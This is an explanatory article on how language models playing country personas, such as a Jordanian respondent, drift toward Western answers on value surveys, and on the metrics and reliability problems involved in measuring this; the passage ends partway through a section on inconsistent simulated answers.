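# Western Value Defaults in Language Models Simulating Non-Western Users

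## Simulated users, value surveys and preference data

A simulated user is a language model playing a described person by answering questions, chatting or choosing between replies as that person would. Researchers use simulated users to fill in surveys, test chatbots and produce preference data used to train later models. Many of the people described live outside the West. The question is whether a model playing them answers as people in their countries do, or gives answers closer to those of Americans and Europeans.

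A country persona is an instruction to a model to answer as someone from a particular country, such as a woman living in Jordan, with or without further details like age or job. A researcher can then ask the model a survey question that real Jordanians have answered, such as "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. In the World Values Survey (2021) data file for the 2014 round in Jordan, 1,097 of 1,200 people chose 10, or 91.4% before any weighting. If the model keeps answering 4, anyone can check this data and see that it is wrong.

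Later the researcher shows the same model a message from someone whose father has just died, with two chatbot replies. One suggests a grief counsellor and some time alone, and the other suggests staying close to the family and praying together. No table shows which reply the woman in Jordan would prefer. She might want the family and the prayers, or that assumption might be a cliché and she would choose whichever reply paid more attention to what the person wrote. Either way, the model picks one, the choice is labelled "Jordan" and added to a dataset, and a company may train its next model on it.

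Most of what researchers know comes from survey questions, because a model's answers can be compared with those of real respondents. But much of the practical worry is about choices like the one between the two condolence replies.

### From base model to assistant

A chatbot starts as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Because a base model only continues text, it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They first train the model to imitate example replies, then train it on preferences. People (or models standing in for people) compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the training makes the model more likely to produce replies like those marked better.

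Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the "human preferences" of the technical literature are the judgments of particular annotators, and that managers and clients often decide which values those annotators should favour. For example, the Anthropic model that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* was trained mostly on English text, and the people who gave feedback on its helpfulness were mainly North Americans.

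A preference dataset contains prompts, candidate replies, and a record of which reply was preferred. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, write each record as four items: the prompt, the reply the person preferred, the reply they rejected, and some information about them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, compares how much more probable each reply in a pair has become than it was in the starting model, and adjusts the model to widen the gap in favor of the preferred reply.

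Standard DPO uses the prompt and the two replies, but not the identity of the person who chose between them. If a dataset combines two thousand choices by Jordanians with two thousand by Texans, the method has four thousand pairs and no record of which group made which choice. Kirk and colleagues note that a model can still learn some of the difference indirectly, because people with different preferences also tend to ask different things. But if both groups ask for help with the same kind of bereavement and want opposite replies, the method cannot satisfy both.

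### Why developers simulate people

Saving money is the obvious reason to simulate users, though the cost of a single study can be modest. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or roughly £5,500 in participants' pay. But a developer who wants to compare a dozen versions of a model in forty countries would have to pay participants, and wait to recruit them, many times over. A simulated panel is available at any hour and can repeat the task without fatigue. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that act without waiting for a request, also cites privacy and the cost of deploying a test system in people's daily lives.

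Recruiting people in some countries may be the harder problem. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained models toward the values of five countries and wanted local people to judge the results. Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, had enough people in India, Brazil and Japan but too few in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so the study had no human evaluation in those two countries. Simulated judges are most tempting where real ones are hard to recruit, but without real Zimbabwean judges, for example, nobody can check how good the simulated ones are.

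Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants and hold the conversations itself. The simulated users ranked the four competing models in the same overall order as the humans had, but they were poor at matching individual participants' choices. The overall ranking could be enough for a developer who only wants to know which model wins, but collecting preferences country by country requires much more.

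### The surveys and the map

Most of the studies use the World Values Survey (WVS) as their human reference. The survey has run since 1981, and *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that it has covered over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries. Each national team gives a common questionnaire, usually face to face, to a sample meant to represent the whole country. Researchers often combine the WVS with its European counterpart, the EVS. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from the German archive GESIS, contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories.

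The Jordanian interviews behind those answers took place in Arabic over eight days in June 2018, and the American ones in spring 2017, so a study that tests a 2026 model against this file compares the model with people as they were eight or nine years ago. A new round began in 2024, but according to the World Values Survey (2025), the researchers who lead each country's survey must raise the money for fieldwork themselves, and a year into the round several countries were still looking for it. The British team's grant for 2026 was £1 million.

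The Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, focus more on current affairs. They cover politics, technology, religion and views of other countries. Across 34 countries, Pew found that a median of 45% of people said a person must believe in God to be moral, with large differences between regions. The 2026 survey covered 36 nations and about 42,000 people, according to The Wire's *The World Has Lost Faith in Trump, India Remains Uncertain* (2026). Pew's *Methodology* (2026) describes a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews with national samples. Durmus and colleagues drew on both Pew and the WVS for GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 survey questions to put to models.

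Hundreds of questions make an unwieldy yardstick, so many studies use the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales using ten WVS questions:

- The scale from traditional to secular-rational values concerns religion, authority and national pride. "How important is God in your life?" is one of its questions.
- The scale from survival to self-expression values runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to trust, tolerance and political activism. One of its questions asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with people.

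Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map. They put the ten answers on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture as much as possible of the difference between respondents. They kept the two combinations that captured the most, scored every respondent on both, and averaged the scores within each country to place it as a single point on the map. These two combinations capture 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so the map leaves out most of the differences between respondents even on these questions.

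Tao and colleagues also asked models the questions. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt names no country or person. Of the 107 countries and territories on the map, Jordan was the farthest from GPT-4o's default answers. Naming Jordan in the prompt closed most of that gap.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) also describes the long movement of populations toward the secular, self-expressive corner of the map as an "emancipatory moral progression". Many people would dispute that description, but the dispute doesn't affect how simulated users should be judged. A model playing a Jordanian should answer as Jordanians do, so answers that would place it nearer to Sweden on the map are wrong, whichever country's values one prefers.

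### "Western" is not one answer either

Researchers use the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) for the populations over-represented in their samples and now in training data. The term is a useful warning about over-representation but close to useless as a description of what those people believe. In World Values Survey (2024) data, 39.3% of US respondents in 2017 rated the importance of God in their lives at 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, and 15.7% rated it at 1. The most common US answer, 10, was also the most common in Jordan. In the Netherlands in 2022, the most common answer was 1, chosen by 37%. A claim that a model leans "Western" on religion therefore has to specify which Western population it refers to.

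The American figures also show that a country's average is not the same as its culture. Averaging the people who answered 10 with those who answered 1 produces a moderately religious American who resembles neither group. National samples also miss some people. The joint WVS file lists Hindi as the only interview language for India, where hundreds of millions of people speak something else at home. Durmus and colleagues concede that averaging by country hides a great deal of disagreement within each one, and call it a simplification they had to make, which is probably true. The average is still the best check available for most countries, as long as readers remember that it pools the answers of about 1,200 people, interviewed in a particular month and in whatever languages the interviewers spoke.

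### Drift, overshoot and loss of variety

A simulated population can fail to match a real one in several ways, which studies of cultural bias don't always distinguish. Suppose a survey asks whether adults should consult their parents before changing jobs, and scores "always" as 3, "sometimes" as 2 and "never" as 1. All the figures below are invented.

| Who answers | Always | Sometimes | Never | Average score |
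|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the target country | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Western respondents | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Simulated users with drift | 35% | 30% | 35% | 2.0 |
| Simulated users with overshoot | 75% | 20% | 5% | 2.7 |
| Simulated users with too little variety | 30% | 70% | 0% | 2.3 |

Drift is the shift of simulated users' answers away from those of the target population and toward those of Western respondents. It does not refer to change over time here. In the table, drift has moved the simulated users' answers halfway to the Western ones. Overshoot is a shift in the opposite direction, past the country's real answers and usually toward a stereotype of it, so that a population in which half the people always consult their parents is simulated as one in which three quarters do. Loss of within-country variety is a reduction in the differences between people in the same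 country, and it can leave the average unchanged. The last row of the table has the correct average, 2.3, but is missing the fifth of the population who would never ask their parents.

These errors are easy to confuse or miss. A study that compares only averages would find no error in the last row. A study that reports only how far a model is from the target, without the direction, would not separate drift from overshoot, though the two may well need opposite remedies. Stressing the country more heavily in the prompt might reduce drift, but it could make overshoot worse. Drift on religion and overshoot on family life can also cancel out when researchers average over many questions. Errors can occur together too, as in the overshoot row, where the answers bunch up at "always" and so lose some variety.

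A model that answered 10 to the question about God every time it simulated a Jordanian, like the woman in the example, would show no drift, and its average would be very close to the national one. But it would not represent the 103 people in the 2014 sample who chose another number, including eight who chose 1.

### Many country labels, one set of values

Pluralistic alignment aims to make models serve people with differing values rather than a single average user. This requires data from those people, and the datasets collected from humans so far don't have enough of it. The 2024 PRISM dataset, whose participants Kirk and colleagues re-recruited, covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues note that over 40% of them came from Britain and the United States. The more recent Community Alignment dataset covers only three non-Western countries.

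To make preference data more representative, a developer can write fifty country personas, have each compare thousands of replies, and publish the results as a dataset covering fifty countries. But if every persona picks the reply that an American annotator would have picked, the dataset records only one set of values. Training on it would strengthen those values, while its description would lead buyers to think the representation problem had been solved. A dataset accurately labeled "United States" would do less harm, because anyone using it would know what was missing.

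But agreement between countries doesn't prove drift, because some tastes in chatbot replies may be common. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned one model on everyone's pooled preferences and adapted another to each individual. The pooled model came within 1.5 points of the individual one on a 100-point scale, and participants generally rewarded longer and more specific replies. Grieving people in Amman and Amsterdam may want much the same thing from a chatbot, but the experiment can't show whether they do, since its participants came from a pool that leans Western. Telling a shared taste from drift requires showing the two condolence replies to people in Jordan, which brings back the expense that simulated users were meant to remove.

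## How a model's answers are compared with a country's

When 1,200 Jordanians answer a multiple-choice question, the result is the share who chose each option. A language model can produce the same kind of result because it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. If a prompt ends just before the letter of an option, a researcher can take the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the model's shares. The researcher then calculates how far apart the two sets of shares are. Several measures are in use, and they can rank the same simulated users in different orders.

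*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with sixty US demographic groups in this way. A few months later Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to whole countries with GlobalOpinionQA.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Of the 2,556 questions in the set, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, so most concern politics and particular countries. Many were asked in only a few countries. In the released data file, *llm global opinions*, only Swedes rate Sweden's Moderate Party and only Hungarians judge how Viktor Orbán handled refugees. A country's score is an average over the questions its own people answered, so two countries' scores are based partly on different questions.

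The file also has some errors. For example, one item asks whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism, but it includes answers to other questions. Its Chinese figures are about terrorism, while its American figures are about whether working with other countries solves problems. A few such items would barely change an average over 2,556 items, but anyone using individual questions should check them.

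Durmus and colleagues put the questions to one Anthropic model. Each prompt contained the question and its options, followed by the start of a reply that stopped at an opening bracket, so that only the letter was missing. They also shuffled the order of the options and found that their main conclusions held. For each question they took 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance as the similarity between model and country, then averaged over questions:

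$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Bigl[1 - D\bigl(P_m(q),\,P_c(q)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here *m* is the model, *c* is the country and *n* is the number of questions. *P<sub>m</sub>(q)* is the model's set of probabilities over the options of question *q*, and *P<sub>c</sub>(q)* is the set of shares among that country's respondents. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with the mixture halfway between them. For distributions *P* and *Q*, with *i* running over the options:

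$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}\,,\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

Each sum is large when a distribution gives high probability to options that are less likely under the mixture. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that have no option in common.

One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, and 41.2% of Americans chose it. If everything else counts as a vote for democracy, the model's distribution is (0.0135, 0.9865), the American one is (0.412, 0.588), and the mixture is (0.213, 0.787). The two sums come to 0.267 and 0.145. Their average is 0.206, the square root of that is 0.454, and the similarity is therefore 0.546. The same arithmetic for Turkey and Russia gives:

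| | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no country named | 1.35% | |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.22 |

(Natural logarithms would turn these into 0.62, 0.58 and 0.35. The order is the same, but scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same base.)

The model's answers are closest to the Americans' but still far from them. On this question, the similarity between Americans and Turks is 0.94. Between Americans and Russians it is 0.63, which is still higher than between Americans and the model. A coin toss between the two options would have been closer than the model to all three populations, scoring 0.92 for the United States, 0.99 for Turkey and 0.70 for Russia. The model showed a near-unanimous preference for democracy, which none of these populations shares but which happened to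 lie on the American side.

Saying that a model's answers are "closest to Americans" ranks Americans against other groups, but readers often take it to mean that the answers are close to those Americans give. Santurkar and colleagues found that, on most topics, models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. That is a low level of agreement for models whose answers many people would describe as American.

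### Three ways of asking

In their first experiment, Durmus and colleagues asked the model the survey questions in their original wording, without naming a country. Its default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

In the second experiment, each prompt named one of six countries, as in "How would someone from Russia answer the following question". This is a forecasting prompt rather than a country persona, since the model had to predict a Russian's answer, not play a Russian. Averaged over the questions, the model's answers became most similar to those of the country in the prompt, though the results for some single questions look much worse.

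One survey question is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, with "depends on the situation" as a further option. With no country named, the model assigned a probability of 67.3% to "depends" and 0.8% to "unacceptable". With Russia named, it assigned 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable". In Pew Research Center's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014), 40% of Russians surveyed in 2013 said acceptable, 30% unacceptable, 10% not a moral issue and 15% that it depends, and 4% gave no answer. Durmus and colleagues excluded those who gave no answer, which raises the Russian figures to 42% acceptable and 32% unacceptable. The corresponding figures for Americans are 30% and 31%.

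Russians were no more likely than Americans to condemn sex outside marriage, and they were more likely to call it acceptable. The model's default answer had been 31 points too low on "unacceptable", and naming Russia made it 42 points too high. The model explained its answer by citing traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality. This was a bad case of overshoot in an experiment where answers improved on average. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model had seen little text about particular countries and so had learned only superficial associations, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

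For the third experiment, the researchers had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, with no country named. This changed its answers very little. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than like Russians. Poor translation probably isn't the reason, since native speakers rated samples of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. In one example, Pew had asked whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protest or whether the government should be able to prevent it, and 57% of Turks sided with the government. Given the forecasting prompt, which asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model also sided with the government, but it defended free speech when asked the question in Turkish.

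### Scales with an order

The Jensen–Shannon distance treats the options as unrelated labels. This suits the question about unmarried sex, whose options have no natural order, but it works badly for most survey questions because their options are ordered. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a question with four options running from "a great deal" to "not at all". Suppose every person answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". Both models get a similarity of 0 because neither ever gives the people's answer, even though the first is nearly right.

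Their remedy was the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as heaps of earth placed along the scale. The distance is the least work that turns one set of heaps into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. For ordered options there is a simple formula:

$$W(P,Q)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\bigl|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\bigr|$$

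*N* is the number of options and *F<sub>P</sub>(k)* is the share of answers at option *k* or below. Dividing by *N* − 1, the number of steps from the first option to the last, keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the four-option example, the model that answers "a fair amount" is now at distance 0.33 and the one that answers "not at all" is at distance 1.

The order of the answers matters even more on the WVS's ten-point scales. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a group of middle-aged American men of whom 37% chose 10 on a question about religion, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. A measure that ignores order has no basis for treating this as a larger error than a concentration of answers at 9, which is much closer to 10.

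The Wasserstein distance needs answer options that have an order, and gives arbitrary results when they don't. For unordered questions, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses Jensen–Shannon for those questions, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein. These differences make it hard to compare scores across studies.

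Whichever distance a study uses, the result is easier to interpret if we also know how far people are from each other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared how models and human annotators labelled political speeches. The total variation distance was 0.49 between a group of models and the humans, only slightly more than the 0.45 between different groups of the human annotators.

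"Don't know" answers also complicate the comparison, because the GlobalOpinionQA file keeps them as an option on some items and drops them on others. When Pew Research Center asked Pakistanis the democracy-or-economy question, 42% chose the economy, 38% chose democracy and 21% didn't know. If the last group is dropped, those who chose the economy become a majority.

### Averages and spread

Some studies compare only averages. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean absolute error, which it defines as the gap between the model's average answer and the country's, divided by the length of the scale and averaged over questions. It also measures how much answers vary within a country, using normalized variance. This is the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance the scale allows,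 which occurs when half the people choose one end and half the other.

The invented question about consulting parents before changing jobs shows how the measures differ. In the target country, 50% answer "always", 30% "sometimes" and 20% "never". The table compares those answers with the three faulty panels and with a fourth panel that copies the Western respondents (20%, 30% and 50%).

| Simulated users | Error in the average | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Normalized variance (target: 0.61) |
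|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drift | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| With overshoot | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| With too little variety | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Copying Western respondents | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The panel with too little variety has a perfect average but the worst Jensen–Shannon similarity in the table, worse even than the panel that copies Westerners. It ties with the overshooting panel on Wasserstein distance, although their errors are quite different. The Western copy matches the target's variance exactly because its shares are the target's in reverse. No column shows the direction of the error, so a researcher has to keep the error's sign or also measure the distance to Western respondents to tell drift from overshoot.

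The term "mean absolute error" can also mislead because it has two meanings. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) pairs each simulated user with one real WVS respondent, whose age, religion and general outlook go into the prompt, and averages the absolute differences between their answers. This measure can favor uniform answers. On the parents question, scored from 1 to 3, a panel with exactly the right shares but with answers assigned to individuals at random is off by 0.82 points on average, while a panel in which everybody answers "sometimes" is off by 0.70.

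The same thing happens with accuracy, the proportion of respondents whose exact answer the model predicts. Ziaei calculated that always predicting the commonest answer for each country and question would be right 63.2% of the time, with no within-country variety at all. The best of the sixteen models in the study managed 57.9%. To catch this, Ziaei reports the spread of the simulated answers as a fraction of the spread among people, using standard deviations where Abels and colleagues use variances. (A panel with half the human standard deviation has only a quarter of the human variance, so the two figures aren't interchangeable either.)

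It is harder to name a best model when several measures are compared. The most accurate model, a version of the open model Tulu 3 with extra training on WVS answers, missed by 0.78 points per person, and its answers had half the spread of people's. The base model Llama 3.1 70B missed by 1.12 points, and its answers spread 22% more widely than people's. Yet their Wasserstein distances, which Ziaei does not divide by the length of the scale, were nearly equal at 0.55 and 0.52. Reporting only that distance would have made the two models look equally good, although one gave answers that were too uniform and the other gave answers that were too scattered.

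### Whether a shift helps

A large change after a country's name enters the prompt is easy to mistake for a good one. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, who compared several ways of mentioning a country, therefore separate the size of the change from its usefulness. Let *B* be the model's default answer in English, *R* its answer with the country in the prompt, *H* the distribution of human answers in that country, and *d* a distance between 0 and 1 (Wasserstein for ordered questions, total variation for the rest). Then:

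$$\text{shift}=d(B,R)\qquad\qquad \text{directional alignment}=d(B,H)-d(R,H)$$

For a country persona, directional alignment is the default gap minus the persona gap. It is positive if the persona moved the model's answers closer to those of the country's people and negative if it moved them farther away.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that people in a country answer a five-point question as follows: 10% choose 1, 20% choose 2, 40% choose 3, 20% choose 4 and 10% choose 5. The model's default answer is 2, which leaves a default gap of 0.30. These are the possible results of adding the persona:

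| Answer with the persona | Shift | Persona gap | Directional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The move from 2 to 5 is the largest shift in the table. It is in the right direction, but it takes the model so far past most people that the score is negative. A move from 2 to 4 covers half the scale and scores zero. Answers of 5 and 1 both score −0.20, so the score can't be used to tell overshoot from a move in the wrong direction, which would be drift if Western respondents cluster at the low end.

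The Anthropic model did something similar in 2023. It mostly agreed that most people are better off in a free market. When asked how someone from Turkey would answer, it switched to "mostly disagree" and gave a fluent account of Turkish ambivalence about capitalism, although most Turkish respondents had agreed with the statement. Wedgwood and colleagues also found negative scores in 2026. When they asked Qwen3-235B to forecast answers from Great Britain, Canada and the United States, its answers changed noticeably, but the scores were −0.020, −0.030 and −0.012. Only about a quarter of the items improved, while about 40% got worse.

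These numbers are small, and so are the positive ones. With a country persona, GPT-5.4's answers shifted by 0.193 on average and its directional alignment was 0.031, starting from a default gap of 0.344. The scores are small partly because a single answer can't match people who disagree with each other. In the invented example, even the best possible answer, 3, leaves a gap of 0.20. The study's 21,008 answers work out at exactly one for each combination of question, country, model and prompt, so the same limit applies wherever a population is divided. A score of 0.031 is still poor, but the best possible score would have been well below 0.344.

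The score also depends on where a model starts. A model whose default answers are already close to a country's has little room to improve, while one that starts far away can score well by closing only part of the gap. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked for forecasts, Jordan was the best-scoring country for three of the four models, and the three English- and French-speaking countries in which Qwen failed scored poorly for every model. This doesn't mean that the models forecast Jordanians more accurately than Britons, because accuracy depends on the gap that remained after the shift.

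## Whether survey scores for models are reliable

All of these measures depend on a model's answers to survey questions being stable, and they may not be. A researcher might ask a model how important religion is, with options running from "very important" down to "not at all important", and then ask again with the list reversed. If the answer changes, the score partly measures the order of the options.

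Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind most survey studies of models:

- **Stability:** a model's cultural leaning stays the same when only the format of the questions changes.
- **Extrapolability:** its leaning on a few issues predicts its leaning on others.
- **Steerability:** a prompt can make it answer as people from a particular country do.

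They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that none of the assumptions holds in general. Their evidence is strongest on stability.

### Changing the format

For the stability test, Khan and colleagues took 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, and separately changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of an option. They compared the resulting shifts with the standard deviation between the countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

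They also looked for preferences that models show without being asked about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs into pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning with the rating had the largest effect. It strongly changed preferences between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook (effect size 0.770) but barely affected preferences about hierarchy (0.015).

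Some of the changes were less trivial than the study suggests. It treats the roles of hiring manager, career coach and job applicant as interchangeable, but only the manager's prompt described an organization "focused on improvement and progress." A manager at such a place might reasonably prefer a candidate who thinks long-term, and the role made the most difference to the preference for long-term thinking.

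Survey scores also depend on how a model picks its words. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 WVS questions to four small models and measured the squared difference between their answers and each country's averages. When Mistral 7B reasoned first and the answers came from many random samples, its difference from the United States was 0.022, about the same as between Western countries. When the same model always took the most probable next word, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times that between Germany and Iran. Part of the increase arises because a single answer often can't match an average, but many published studies use a single answer.

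Some of this instability probably comes from a tendency in models to favour one end of the scale, whatever the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested for this with personality questionnaires that contain opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other. Across 56 models, however, those that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with its opposite. The tendency accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. It was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear.

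On the cultural map, a model that favors high numbers would look liberal about abortion and homosexuality, where 10 means "always justifiable", but devout on the question about God. Some models in Meyer and colleagues' study favored high numbers and others low ones, so this bias explains why models differ better than it explains why they would all look Western.

### From one issue to another, and from one country to another

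To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues used a questionnaire based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Each model played 13 of 65 countries. The researchers sorted the countries into groups using all six dimensions, then sorted them again using fewer, and checked whether the groups matched. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance.

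The real national data showed much the same pattern, so summarizing any culture from a few questions is risky, whether the answers come from people or models. For simulated users, a study of drift on religion provides little evidence about drift on family life.

The steerability result looks much worse for models. Khan and colleagues told them to answer as a typical person from one of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Using software to search for a better prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a population than a model is.

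That comparison is probably unfair, because a real person would also fail a test that represents each country by its average answer. Two countries that average 0.45 and 0.55 on a question are only 0.10 apart, but nobody can answer 0.45 on a four-point scale. The nearest option, 0.33, is 0.12 away from the first country's average, and a resident who chooses the lowest option is 0.45 away from it. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 is more informative, because it shows how much conclusions about steerability depend on the prompt.

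Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked the model to compare saving a person from each of 11 countries. When the options included "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared. They argue that the ranking is largely a product of the format, which seems right as a criticism of claims about the model's deep values. But a simulated user producing preference data often has to choose one of two replies, as with the two condolence messages. Any preference that appears only under a forced choice would still go into the dataset.

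### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked how much of a model's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map is noise. They put the map's ten questions to 12 models and separated the variation in the answers into three parts:

- *σ<sub>seed</sub>* is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt runs ten times with different random seeds.
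- *σ<sub>prompt</sub>* is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instruction. These combine ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone.
- *σ<sub>culture</sub>* is the standard deviation between the models' average answers to the question. Nguyen and Ahmad call this the cultural signal.

For model *m* and question *q*, the noise-to-signal ratio is then:

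$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

When Mistral 7B rated the importance of God from 1 to 10, the three values were 2.26, 3.74 and 1.90. The sum of the first two divided by the third gives a ratio of 3.16. Excluding refusals, the ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 pairs of model and question (42%). It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral by up to 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

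Even a harmless-looking paraphrase changed the result. In an earlier version of the experiment, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God", partly to avoid refusals, and the median ratio for that question was 1.45. With the survey's own wording, it fell to 0.95.

The term "cultural signal" is misleading, though, because the signal measures how much models differ from each other and doesn't use any country's answers. A ratio above 1 means that asking once can't reliably distinguish a model from the others. The ratio doesn't measure whether the model's answers are closer to those of Americans or Jordanians. If all twelve models gave almost the same liberal answer, the signal would be tiny and the ratio could be huge, even though the shared leaning would be obvious.

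The threshold is also strict, because adding the two kinds of noise assumes the worst case. If the two are independent, they are usually combined as the square root of the sum of their squares, which would lower GPT-4o-mini's ratio on national pride from 1.18 to 0.86. Averaging over many runs and wordings would reduce the random part further. Nine of the twelve models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The median ratio was 1.05 for these and 0.46 for the three commercial models, although the setup allowed no random variation for one of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

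Larger models can still be unstable on particular questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. The 42% figure is therefore best read as a reason for caution about studies that report a model's exact coordinates from a single prompt.

### The Arabic-trained model

Tao and colleagues attributed the Western position of GPT models to their training data. If that is right, a model trained on Arabic text should move toward Arab countries on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this with AceGPT-7B, which had additional training on Arabic text. It gave no usable answer about national pride under any of the 30 prompts, so they couldn't place it on the map. When they filled the gap with the midpoint of the scale, only as an illustration, AceGPT landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern or North African country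 nearby.

They also point out that three Qwen2.5 models, developed in China and trained on a great deal of Chinese text, all fell on the self-expressive side of the map. They therefore interpret the Western default as mainly a result of the survey instrument, which consists of ten questions asked in English, with the answers reduced to two dimensions.

The AceGPT result is weak evidence. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute refusals to safety training on sensitive topics, but AceGPT gave a usable answer to the happiness question under only 6 of the 30 prompts, and happiness is hardly a sensitive topic. It also answered the national pride question in five of ten runs with random sampling. The model may have been bad at following the instructions. All the questions were in English, so the test didn't measure how an Arabic-trained model answers in Arabic.

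The failed test leaves Tao and colleagues' explanation unproven, but it doesn't show that the questionnaire causes the Western leaning. To show that, someone would have to find that the leaning disappears when the same models answer a different questionnaire or respond in another language.

### Answers that don't hang together

A model could give stable answers, in the same proportions as a country's people on each question, and still simulate a population that doesn't exist. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, half say that religion should play a larger role in society, and half say that mothers of young children should stay at home.

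| Who answers | Yes to both | Yes on religion only | Yes on mothers only | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Simulated users with unrelated answers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Simulated users with rigid answers | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

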